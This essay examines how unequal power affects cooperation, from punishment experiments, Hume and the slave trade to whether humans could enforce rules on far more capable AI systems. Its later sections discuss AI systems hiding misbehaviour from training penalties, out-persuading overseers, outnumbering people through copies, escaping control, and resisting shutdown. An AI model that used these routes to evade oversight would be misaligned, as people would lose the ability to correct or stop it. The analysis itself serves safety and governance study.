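The standard experiment on punishment gives everyone the same power. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, had 240 students play in groups of four whose members changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. Members could pay to take money from one another, at a third of the amount taken. Although punishers could not expect to gain, 84 percent of the students punished at least once. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. Many people will evidently pay to enforce a norm when they have no material reason to, a sign that they have internalized it.

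Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, let some group members punish more effectively than others. These groups cooperated as well as groups whose members had equal punishing power, provided the average effectiveness was the same. The stronger members contributed about as much as the weaker ones, but they punished more and earned more. So cooperation does not require exactly equal power. But the others could still punish even the strongest member, and the experiment does not show what happens when one member cannot be punished at all.

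In *Social Dilemmas among Unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied players who cannot fine each other and whose only leverage against free riders is to contribute less themselves. In the mathematical model, extreme inequality prevents cooperation, because a rich player loses little when a poor one stops contributing. Some inequality can help, though. In their experiment, groups did best when the more productive members started with more money, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive members started with more. Fixed ranks may do more damage. Lozano and colleagues cite an experiment in which steep hierarchies reduced cooperation among people who could not change their position.

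Equal power to punish can also fail to produce cooperation. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play the same game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every group member. Students would earn 32 tokens each if everyone contributed everything and 20 if everyone contributed nothing, but each student always earned more by keeping their own tokens. The groups played ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

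In every city, people punished free riders. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly. Such punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Revenge explains part of the punishment of cooperators. Players did not know who had punished them, but those who had lost money to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, perhaps guessing that cooperators were responsible.

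When players in 16 cities could punish one another, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of their tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative. In cities where people punished cooperators more, free riders raised their contributions less after being fined (a rank correlation of −0.87). Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. All players had the same power to hurt one another, so equality of power supports cooperation only where people already agree on what deserves punishment.

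### What holding power does to people

On a simple evolutionary argument, people will exploit power when they have it. Anyone strong enough to take what he wants without consequences often has a better option than cooperating, so natural selection should have favoured a tendency to notice such strength and use it. If so, the same people should behave worse when they have more power over others.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, who could increase their own earnings by reducing the group's total. Among 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and more freedom in dividing the money. In a second experiment with 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from being corrupted by power.

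Less direct studies have replicated poorly. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues reported that people they had prompted to feel powerful were worse at taking another person's point of view. The Many Labs 3 project (2016) repeated one of these experiments at about 20 universities and found no such effect. Feeling powerful for a few minutes is very different from having power, so the failed replication is weak evidence about rulers. But it removes one popular reason for thinking that power quickly changes how people think.

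Handgraaf, Van Dijk and colleagues (2008), in *Less Power or Powerless?*, found a pattern that the evolutionary argument does not predict. One person divided a sum of money, and the experiments varied how much the recipient could hurt that person by refusing the offer. Offers fell as the recipient's power shrank, but rose again when the recipient had none, apparently because the people dividing the money stopped bargaining and began to feel responsible for the recipient. A recipient with a little power could therefore end up worse off than one with none. This is good evidence that fear is not the only restraint on the powerful, although the recipients were fellow participants, and people have often treated animals and conquered peoples far worse.

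Another problem with the argument is that feeling powerful was risky in a band that killed bullies. A man who believed himself beyond punishment was often wrong, and the mistake could get him killed. Selection might therefore have favoured caution or a sense of responsibility even in strong men. But this reply applies only to the amounts of power that people have had during most of their evolution. It gives no reason to expect restraint in someone who correctly believes he cannot be punished.

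### How much survives without enforcement

Much decent behaviour survives when nobody can enforce it, but it is partial and unreliable. Dictators in economic games give roughly 70 percent as much as people whose offers can be refused, but more than a third give nothing. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) asked people to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. From the distribution of reports, they estimated that 39 percent were completely honest and about 20 percent lied as much as they could. Many of the rest lied a little, apparently because they wanted some of the money but also wanted to think of themselves as honest.

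Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, found similar differences in what people will pay to correct unfairness between others. They tested 157 students in a laboratory and 1,258 people online. Each participant saw one person take more than half of a sum of money and could pay either to punish the taker or to help the victim. The students paid to help in 25 percent of cases and to punish in 18 percent, and they did so less often as the price rose. The researchers sorted people into three types. "Justice warriors" tended to act against any inequality, "pragmatic helpers" acted when their money would help the victim a lot, and "rational moralists" looked for the cheapest way to meet an acceptable standard. A rational moralist would probably behave well only while doing so required little sacrifice.

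Societies also differ. Without punishment, the students in Herrmann's 16 cities contributed between 25 and 58 percent of their tokens on average, depending on the city. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, repeated the private die roll with 2,568 young people in 23 countries. Those from countries with more corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud claimed more money, although few in any country lied as much as they could. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who grow up where powerful offenders go unpunished may become less honest. If so, conscience can restrain people for a while after enforcement stops, but each new generation may need to see rules enforced to develop one.

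## How humans treat beings that cannot retaliate

People learn a conscience from rules that their own group enforces, and those rules mainly protect members who could help to enforce them. It is less clear how people behave towards those who have never been able to punish anyone. In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concluded that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and only our kindness would restrain us.

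Hume thought rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. If food and clothing were unlimited, he argued, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever will keep him afloat. A rule against robbing creatures who can never retaliate would not benefit the strong, so Hume expected no such rule to arise.

Duties of humanity need not be weaker than duties of justice. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) argues that Hume thought a father's duty to care for his children was as strict as the duty to repay a debt, though the feelings behind the two duties differ. Sympathy leads directly to care for a child, while people approve of repaying debts because they see the value of the general rule. British parishes in Hume's time had a legal duty to support the destitute,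 so a duty of humanity could also be a legal duty.

Whether beings can retaliate helps predict how others will treat them. People who can punish one another have a selfish reason to be just, even to someone they dislike. The creatures Hume imagined, which are too weak to retaliate, would have to rely on being liked or pitied.

Hume thought that animals plainly cannot retaliate against humans. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had "tempted us to imagine" the same relation with them, and that Europeans had then treated them without justice or even humanity. So in his own example, the kindness he was counting on to protect the powerless failed. He was more hopeful about women. Men acting together are strong enough to keep women in subjection, he wrote, but women can usually charm enough individual men to break up the alliance.

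### Whether mutual advantage can protect the weak

Hume's result also follows from contractarian theories of morality, in which moral rules are the ones self-interested people would agree to because everyone who joins does better than without an agreement. The best-known modern version is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose ten people produce 100 units of food and share it equally, so that each gets 10. If an eleventh person joins and adds 12 units, everyone's share rises to about 10.2. If she adds only 4, it falls to about 9.5, and the ten do better without her. Gauthier accepted this consequence, writing in a passage that Sugden quotes that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

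A person can also gain a place in the agreement by being dangerous, since the others will make concessions for peace. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) therefore distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability, the inability to contribute and the inability to threaten. Someone vulnerable in both ways has no power, because she can neither withhold a contribution nor do harm.

Allen Buchanan, quoted in Schmidtz's *The Limits of Reciprocity* (2012), objects that contractarianism cannot judge how a society decides who counts as a contributor. Someone who cannot walk may contribute a great deal where buildings have ramps and very little where they have only stairs. The people who choose between ramps and stairs help decide who will be useful, and then exclude the others as useless. This is a strong objection to contractarianism as an account of what people owe each other, but it does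 not weaken the theory as a prediction of what the powerful will do, because self-interested builders will install ramps only if they expect to gain.

Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, argues that rough equality is too narrow a basis for justice, because people live together out of love, compassion and a wish for justice as well as for advantage. She mainly criticizes John Rawls, who accepted Hume's account of when justice applies and conceded that his own theory might fail for animals and for people with disabilities. The theory could be changed so that the people making the agreement act as trustees for those who cannot take part. Nussbaum replies that disabled people would then count only because somebody else cared about them.

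Peter Vanderschraaf defends the contractarian approach. He discussed the problem in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), and his later book *Strategic Justice* offers a model that Eriksson explains in detail. People meet repeatedly in pairs, with changing partners. One person produces a good and decides how much to share. The other is sometimes active, able to destroy the good if the offer is too low, and sometimes inactive, forced to accept any offer. Everyone follows the rule of offering half to any innocent partner. Anyone who offers an innocent partner less becomes guilty, and then others offer him nothing and active partners reject his offers.

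This rule protects people when they can do nothing for themselves, and everyone gains from it because everyone is sometimes in that position. A person gains even if all the partners he shares with are inactive, provided he is inactive more than about 29 percent of the time. The rule could also protect somebody who is always inactive and cannot punish those who give her nothing, because others will punish them.

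Eriksson accepts the mathematics of Vanderschraaf's model but rejects the conclusion, because the model doesn't explain why selfish people would choose to protect someone who will never contribute. If they can tell who that person is, they could adopt a rule that protects everyone else, and every contributor would have more. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that a system based on mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that it might not, and Vanderschraaf's model answers only the first.

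Sugden suggests how the generous rule might come about anyway. In some British working-class communities before the welfare state, people took up a collection when a fellow worker was sick. Once everyone accepts that those who are well should contribute, it is a small step to say that they should contribute if they can, and to include someone who never can. Sympathy or habit extends the rule, and people then keep following it because they would otherwise risk losing their own claim to help. On this account, the powerless depend on being included by people who can withhold help from each other.

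### Slavery and conquest

The Atlantic slave trade shows how little sympathy can achieve on its own. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), traders landed 771,000 enslaved Africans in the Caribbean, the United States and Brazil in the 1790s alone, and British ships carried about half of all those transported between 1791 and 1805. Most Britons had by then regarded slavery as immoral for decades, yet no significant British group pressed for action against it before the early 1780s. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* (2023), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses people who were horrified to learn about the trade and then did nothing. They felt sympathy, but acting on it would have been difficult, and the victims were far away.

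Enslaved people had more power to resist than Hume's creatures. Because owners needed their labour, enslaved people could harm them by working slowly, breaking tools or running away, and sometimes they rebelled. Owners spent heavily on overseers, patrols and punishments to prevent this. Slavery was therefore a great inequality of power, maintained by force, between people who would otherwise have been roughly equal.

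Conquerors have often treated people worse when those people were less able to fight back. Māori had acquired thousands of muskets by 1840, when the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many of their chiefs, although settlers later took most of their land. Aboriginal Tasmanians fought with spears and clubs and got no treaty. Within about thirty years of the first British settlement in 1803, violence and disease had reduced them from several thousand people to a few hundred at most. The comparison suggests that the ability to fight back won Māori some respect, but their much larger population and the greater influence of humanitarian campaigners in London by 1840 may also have helped.

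People who dominate others in this way can still be equals among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism describes two books that make this point, Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* (1989) and Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997). Pateman argues that men have in effect agreed among themselves to rule women, and Mills argues that white people have in effect agreed to rule everyone else. A forager band that kills its bullies is a coalition of equals, and so was a company of slave traders. Equality of power may restrain members of such a group from harming one another while making them more dangerous to outsiders.

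### Farmed animals and pets

Farmed animals are the closest real match to Hume's creatures, except perhaps in reasoning ability. A bull can injure a farmer, but no herd can make farming unprofitable by resisting. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Breeders have produced meat chickens that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, and many grow too heavy for their legs. Many laying hens live in cages that give each bird less floor space than a sheet of typing paper. Few people who eat these animals want them to suffer, but buyers benefit from cheap meat and eggs every day and rarely see the suffering.

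People have also passed laws to protect animals. Britain banned cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, and the European Union's ban on the barest cages for hens took effect in 2012. Animals could not demand these laws or reward anyone for them, but people who sympathized with animals could vote and lobby on their behalf. Such laws usually exclude cases where protection would be expensive. The main American law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens, which make up the great majority of land animals killed for food there.

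People treat pets much better than farm animals. Americans spend well over 100 billion dollars a year on their pets. A dog has no more power over people than a pig has, so power cannot explain the difference. There is also no good reason to think that pigs suffer less than dogs. But people keep dogs for company and pigs for meat, and they grow attached to animals that live with them. Thousands of years of breeding have also made dogs easier to love.

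The encyclopedia's entry describes how a person's attachment to an animal could protect it even among people who otherwise care only about themselves. Bob may refuse to cooperate with Jane unless she promises not to harm his dog. This protects the dog from Jane, but only because Bob is fond of it and has something Jane wants. Bob may also lose interest in the dog, and nobody makes a similar demand on behalf of 80 billion farmed animals.

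### Infants and disabled people

Every living adult was once completely unable to retaliate, and somebody fed and protected them for years. Evolution explains most of this care. According to the biologist William Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when:

rb > c

Here c is the loss to the helper's own reproduction, b is the gain to the relative's, and r is how closely they are related. For a parent and child r is one half, so care can evolve if it adds more than twice as much to the child's reproduction as it takes from the parent's. The child doesn't have to give anything in return.

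The rule gives no reason to help a stranger's baby, for whom r is close to zero, yet people adopt unrelated children and feel protective towards babies they have never seen. This is probably because the feeling responds to signs of infancy, such as a round head, large eyes and helplessness, which were usually a good enough guide to kinship when most babies nearby were relatives. Kittens and puppies trigger it too. Parental feeling therefore extends well beyond its original function, but it does not always protect a parent's own children. Parents in many societies have killed or abandoned newborns they could not raise, and most states now punish parents who abuse their children.

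Severely disabled people are a better test than infants, because many will never contribute as much as their care requires. For most of history people treated them badly, sometimes without gaining anything. Nussbaum reports that one zoo turned away children with Down syndrome to avoid upsetting a chimpanzee. In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts let Cambridge's schools exclude a boy with an intellectual disability because his appearance and behaviour might disturb the other children.

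In 1972 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the city's schools could not exclude disabled children, and that a shortage of money must not affect them more than other children. Congress made this principle national law in 1975. Nussbaum takes these changes in American law as evidence that people pursue justice for its own sake.

She is at least partly right. Disabled children could not threaten anybody, and schooling the most severely disabled would never pay for itself. Argument helped their case, since the court relied on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. But the children had parents who could vote and sue, so kinship and other people's power also helped.

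Self-interest may explain some of the support for care in general. In 1998 nearly a quarter of American households were looking after a relative or friend over fifty, and anyone may become disabled later in life. A selfish person might want insurance against that. But that would not give them a reason to pay for children disabled from birth, so the education law is harder to explain without sympathy or a sense of justice.

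The improvement is also incomplete. In 2009, almost twenty years after Congress banned discrimination against disabled Americans, 19.2 percent of them had jobs, compared with 64.5 percent of other Americans, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013). Impairment itself accounts for some of the gap, but so do employers' discomfort and inaccessible workplaces.

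### What ended the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best evidence that a powerful group will make large sacrifices for people who cannot force it to. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries from continuing it. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 percent of national income in aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996.

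Britain spent only 0.05 percent of national income on the ships, diplomats and courts it used to suppress the slave trade. Most of the remaining cost was lost business, including the slave trade (0.55 percent) and exports to the British Caribbean (0.54 percent). The total therefore depends on how much Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves, which nobody can know exactly. Lost business still counts here because the sacrifice at issue is giving up the profits of exploitation. The losses are visible in sugar production, where the British colonies' share of world output fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850.

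Some French and American observers suspected that Britain's campaign against the slave trade was a cover for control of the seas. Kaufmann and Pape find little to support this, since the naval bases in West Africa had almost no other use and the patrols damaged relations with both countries. They also say the older theory that Britain gave up slavery because it was already becoming unprofitable has been discredited. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also rejects the idea that the trade ended on its own, and credits people who thought it unconscionable and the treaties they made.

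The British abolitionists' core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God would punish the country for slavery and other sins. Kaufmann and Pape think that the wish to reform England moved them more than concern for humanity as a whole. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) similarly finds that a sense of national complicity was crucial in getting individual Britons to sign petitions or give up sugar grown by slaves. Guilt about their own part in slavery seems to have done more to make people act than the sympathy that convinced them it was wrong.

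The Dissenters also had political power, although their three largest churches included only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s. The two main parties were so evenly matched that a small, well-organised group could decide which governed. In 1832 Dissenters helped the Whigs win and could then demand an end to slavery in the colonies. Parliament agreed the next year and voted 20 million pounds in compensation for the slave owners, who had influence in Parliament, and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

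Britain had to force other countries to ban the slave trade. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), its naval patrols took up more than 14 percent of the fleet at their peak, captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. The big drop came after Brazil banned slave imports in 1850, a decision Kaufmann and Pape attribute to British coercion, including a brief war that year. On their account, Brazilian planters stopped importing slaves because Britain could hurt them, even though the slaves could not.

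Enslaved people did much to free themselves. In Saint-Domingue, France's richest Caribbean colony, they revolted in 1791, defeated several European armies, and founded Haiti in 1804. Captives also rebelled at sea, so traders had to pay for larger crews and more weapons. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people joined a revolt at the end of 1831, less than two years before the British Parliament voted for emancipation.

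Historians disagree about how much these revolts contributed to abolition elsewhere. Marques, in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, argues that other scholars have overinterpreted their role. Hilary Beckles, replying in the same volume, Drescher and Emmer's *Who Abolished Slavery?*, calls that argument a misinterpretation. The importance of revolt probably differed between stages of abolition. Revolt ended slavery in Haiti, and the Jamaican rising gave Parliament good reason to fear that keeping slavery would mean more bloodshed. Revolt explains much less of Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade, because captives on their way to Brazil or Cuba had no means of making Britain rescue them.

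### Two readings of the record

On a hopeful view, sympathy evolved among relatives and companions but extends to beings that cannot enforce good treatment. This view predicts that people will treat the powerless better as societies grow richer and learn more about the suffering of the powerless, and that people will sometimes make large sacrifices to help. Abolition, disability law and the first laws against cruelty to animals fit this prediction, but the growth of intensive farming does not, because it happened in what were then the richest and best-informed societies in history.

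A darker reading is that even creatures with sympathy exploit the powerless when the gains are large and regular. If so, people will protect the powerless when doing so requires little sacrifice, or when others who have power insist on it. The treatment of farmed animals and the long history of the slave trade fit this reading well. Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade fits less well, because the people who insisted on it bore part of the cost themselves. But such cases are rare. Kaufmann and Pape chose the campaign because it was the most expensive effort of its kind in modern history, and they know of no other clear example of a state accepting such costs for a moral cause abroad.

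People tend to exploit powerless strangers when it is profitable, but they usually treat their children, their pets and others they are attached to much better. This is evidence against the view that only fear restrains the strong. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because a well-treated infant or dog still has no say in how it is treated, and Hume denied that such a relationship could be called society.

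Neither reading transfers directly to AI systems. The hopeful one depends on feelings that evolved through raising young and living among companions, and an AI system has no such ancestry. It may acquire something similar from human writing or from training, but the history of parental care cannot show whether it has. The darker reading depends on human appetites. People enslaved others to grow sugar, and they cage hens for cheap eggs. An AI system has no use for sugar or eggs, but it might still need land, energy or materials for some other purpose.

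Enslaved people and farmed animals also had allies among the powerful. British abolitionists belonged to the same society as the slave traders and could outvote them, but humans have no guarantee of finding such allies among AI systems. However, developers can still train AI systems before those systems surpass them, whereas enslaved people and farmed animals had little chance to shape the character of those who came to control them.

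## Whether humans could punish AI systems far more capable than themselves

To restrain a bully, the members of a forager band had to do five things: notice what he was doing, agree that it was an offence, act together, impose a cost that mattered to him, and survive his response. People who wanted to punish an AI system would have to do the same. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed 59 percent of the time, and this falls to 3 percent if each step succeeds only half the time. The steps are not really independent, because a more capable system would probably be harder to deal with at every one.

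### Noticing the offence

In a forager camp, everyone can see who takes the meat. An AI system is harder to watch, because it can produce far more than anyone can read, often in fields where few people can check the work. The wider the gap in capability, the fewer people can tell a good plan from a harmful one that looks good. But developers have some advantages that no forager had, because they can record everything a system writes, run it again on the same problem, and study the numbers inside it.

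People are bad at spotting falsehoods in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. These listeners were survey participants in short chats, and inspectors with time and records should do better.

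Punishment can also make later offences harder to notice. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea of restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to a sanction by changing how they offend instead of stopping. If a training penalty is the only sanction, it may teach an AI system to hide the behaviour, unless developers monitor signs that they don't penalise.

### Agreeing on it and acting together

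Among the Ju/'hoansi, people who disagreed with a punishment usually stayed out of it. An AI system that was good at persuasion would therefore only have to keep enough people undecided to avoid punishment, rather than win everyone over.

Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and humans argue for British policies in text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, and 24 to 34 percent did after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something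 else, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

This advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. Overseers could therefore remove much of the advantage by limiting how much a system may write and how fast. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. This fading helps a good deal if a legislature takes a year to decide whether to shut a system down, but little if people have only a day.

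Persuasion may also be weaker outside experiments like these. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a trial with 3,160 people. Some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world.

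These findings are more reassuring about elections than about oversight, because voters can ignore a chatbot, while the people who judge an AI system often have to read what it writes. In these experiments, though, researchers chose what the AI systems argued for, and nobody tested how well a system could argue against its own punishment.

Even people who agree may not act. On 9 November 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. But they promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, so they do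 not yet seem to share a definition of an offence.

The coalition is also incomplete. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the company Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

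Some governments had already asked for more. In September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, warned of serious risks to safety and security. The call sought mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, and was backed by leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

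A forager band can punish someone while half its members stand aside. Punishing an AI system with only some developers taking part is harder, because those who stay out of an agreement keep running their own systems, and customers can switch to them. Each developer also loses money by pausing a system, so each has a reason to let the others go first. But the simplest sanction is for the company that runs a system to switch it off, which requires no coalition. Collective action becomes essential when that company refuses or has lost control of the system.

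### Coalition arithmetic with copies

A human bully has to share his winnings with his supporters, who may desert him, but software can simply run in many copies. Lanchester's square law, which applies when everyone on both sides can attack at once, shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are c copies of a system, each a times as able as a person. The copies have a fighting strength of ac², and N people have a strength of N², so the people win if:

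N > c√a

Defeating 1,000 copies of a system 100 times as able as a person would take more than 10,000 people, or more than 100,000 if the copies can make people fight one at a time. Under the square law, doubling the ability of every copy increases the number of people needed by 41 percent, while doubling the number of copies doubles it. Even if all eight billion people could attack together, they would lose to more than 800 million copies.

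Lanchester's formula is only an analogy here, because it describes fighters who wear each other down, and a conflict with AI might look nothing like that. It also exaggerates the strength of the copies in two ways. Ability in his equations means only fighting ability, and a system that writes software 100 times faster than a person may have no means of hurting anyone. Copies also share hardware, so cutting the power to one data centre stops every copy in it, whereas an army has to defeat soldiers more or less individually.

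In other respects, Lanchester's formula understates the strength of AI systems. It assumes that armies get no reinforcements, but a system with spare hardware could replace lost copies within minutes. Copies might also coordinate better than people do. The formula helps explain why numbers, which protected foragers against a strong man, might not protect people against software, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would be needed.

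### A cost that matters to the system

Foragers could punish almost anyone, because almost everyone wants food, company and a long life. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes three ways to enforce an agent's duties: ending the relationship, legal penalties and informal sanctions. It notes that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Loss of reputation does not deter a system that is indifferent to it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves. A language model often retains nothing between requests unless developers add memory.

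*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the objection that penalties work only on beings that feel fear or pain. It defines agents by their goals, meaning that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. If a system plans ahead, a penalty that would interfere with its goal could change its plan, whether or not it feels anything. This seems right, but it means deterrence will work only on some systems.

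Developers could try to make AI systems easier to punish by making them value their own money or survival. Both *Governing AI Agents* and *Accountability Asymmetry* warn against this, because a system that valued its survival would have a reason to resist shutdown or hide its defects.

When AI systems can be copied, it is also unclear whom to punish. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a scheme in which an agent that breaks the rules loses its registration and can no longer trade with systems that comply, much as medieval courts declared people outlaws. The scheme fails if the offender can return as a new copy with a clean record. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal device called the A-corp to settle which AI is liable.

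### Deterrence and removal

Most of these difficulties concern deterrence, which works only if the offender foresees the punishment. *Deviant Machines* finds no example of deterrence in this classical sense in the AI incidents it examines. But when developers retire or retrain a system, later systems will differ from it even if it never foresaw the change and had no preference about it.

According to the execution hypothesis, humans became calmer over many generations because bands killed their most aggressive members. Developers can make a similar change in AI systems far faster, by retraining a model and then replacing every copy they run.

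Developers still have to detect misaligned systems to remove them. Suppose they test 100 variants of a system, 20 of them misaligned, and discard every misaligned variant they catch. If they catch 90 percent, 2 of the remaining 82 are misaligned. If the variants are so capable that developers catch only half, 10 of the remaining 90 are misaligned. These are the variants that the tests missed, so if developers build the next systems from them, the same tests may catch an even smaller share of the misaligned ones.

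The difference between deterring misaligned AI systems and removing them matters most if humans later lose the power to punish. Deterrence would then end, but a system that behaves well because developers discarded or retrained its misaligned predecessors might continue to, since its behaviour never depended on a threat.

### Surviving the response

Ju/'hoan punishers seldom came to harm, partly because no offender was strong enough to take revenge on a whole camp. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that people could lose this kind of safety if a powerful AI system escaped human control. Once it could replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect on it, and the threat of retaliation might not deter it.

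Foragers could also begin with a mild sanction, such as a joke, at little risk. Mild sanctions are more dangerous against an opponent that can retaliate decisively, because they warn it of what may come next. People might then prefer to do nothing or to go straight to the harshest measure available. Both sides would then have Hobbes's reason for striking first, which is fear of being attacked.

Punishing an AI system can hurt the punishers even if the system does not retaliate. If hospitals and banks relied on it, shutting it down would hurt the people who ordered the shutdown along with everyone else.

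### How far human enforcement could reach

The best argument that people could still enforce rules is that power depends on more than intelligence. In 1954 American officials stripped the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer of his security clearance, although few of them could have followed his physics. He needed the clearance for government work, and they controlled it. People have a similar hold over AI systems, which run on chips in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity.

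Weaker parties also restrain stronger ones through law. In 1974 the United States Supreme Court, which has no army, ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over secret recordings. He obeyed and resigned about two weeks later. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists sanctions a legal system might use against AI agents, including disabling, modifying or destroying them, barring them from certain activities, and confiscating their assets.

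The people in these examples depended on the cooperation of others, and AI systems may not always do so. Nixon's power consisted largely of other people's willingness to follow his orders, which he could not count on if he defied the Court. Oppenheimer could not build a weapons laboratory by himself. An AI system is in much the same position while people run the data centres and carry out its plans. It would be in a stronger position if machines did that work, or if it could pay or persuade enough people to do it.

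Intelligence can also become power over time. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that once AI agents exceed human capabilities, disabling or destroying them may become practically impossible. It also expects problems before then, because developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business.

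Human enforcement probably works up to some gap in capability and fails beyond it. The size of that gap depends on whether people can see enough of what a system is doing and can take away something it needs faster than the system can replace it. A very capable system on a few well-guarded machines might be easier to restrain than a less capable one spread across many machines. Nobody knows how large the gap is, and people could lose the ability to stop a system without noticing, because it might keep behaving well.

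### Living by a superior's goodwill

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people under the power of a far more capable AI system would have lost their freedom even if it always treated them kindly. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. The ability to interfere is enough, even if it is never used. For example, a dog whose kind owner lets it roam the house is free only as long as the owner allows it.

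Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it interfered only for their good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He thinks this would also be true if it asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions, as a government's executive is supposed to do. Citizens are free under a government, he argues, only because they can check it when its reasons fail to convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but people could not overthrow a superintelligence.

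Sparrow thinks that even a guarantee of a superintelligence's permanent friendliness would not make people free, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that fixing its motives in place would increase the risk that its idea of people's interests would drift away from their own. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to pursue AI research at all.

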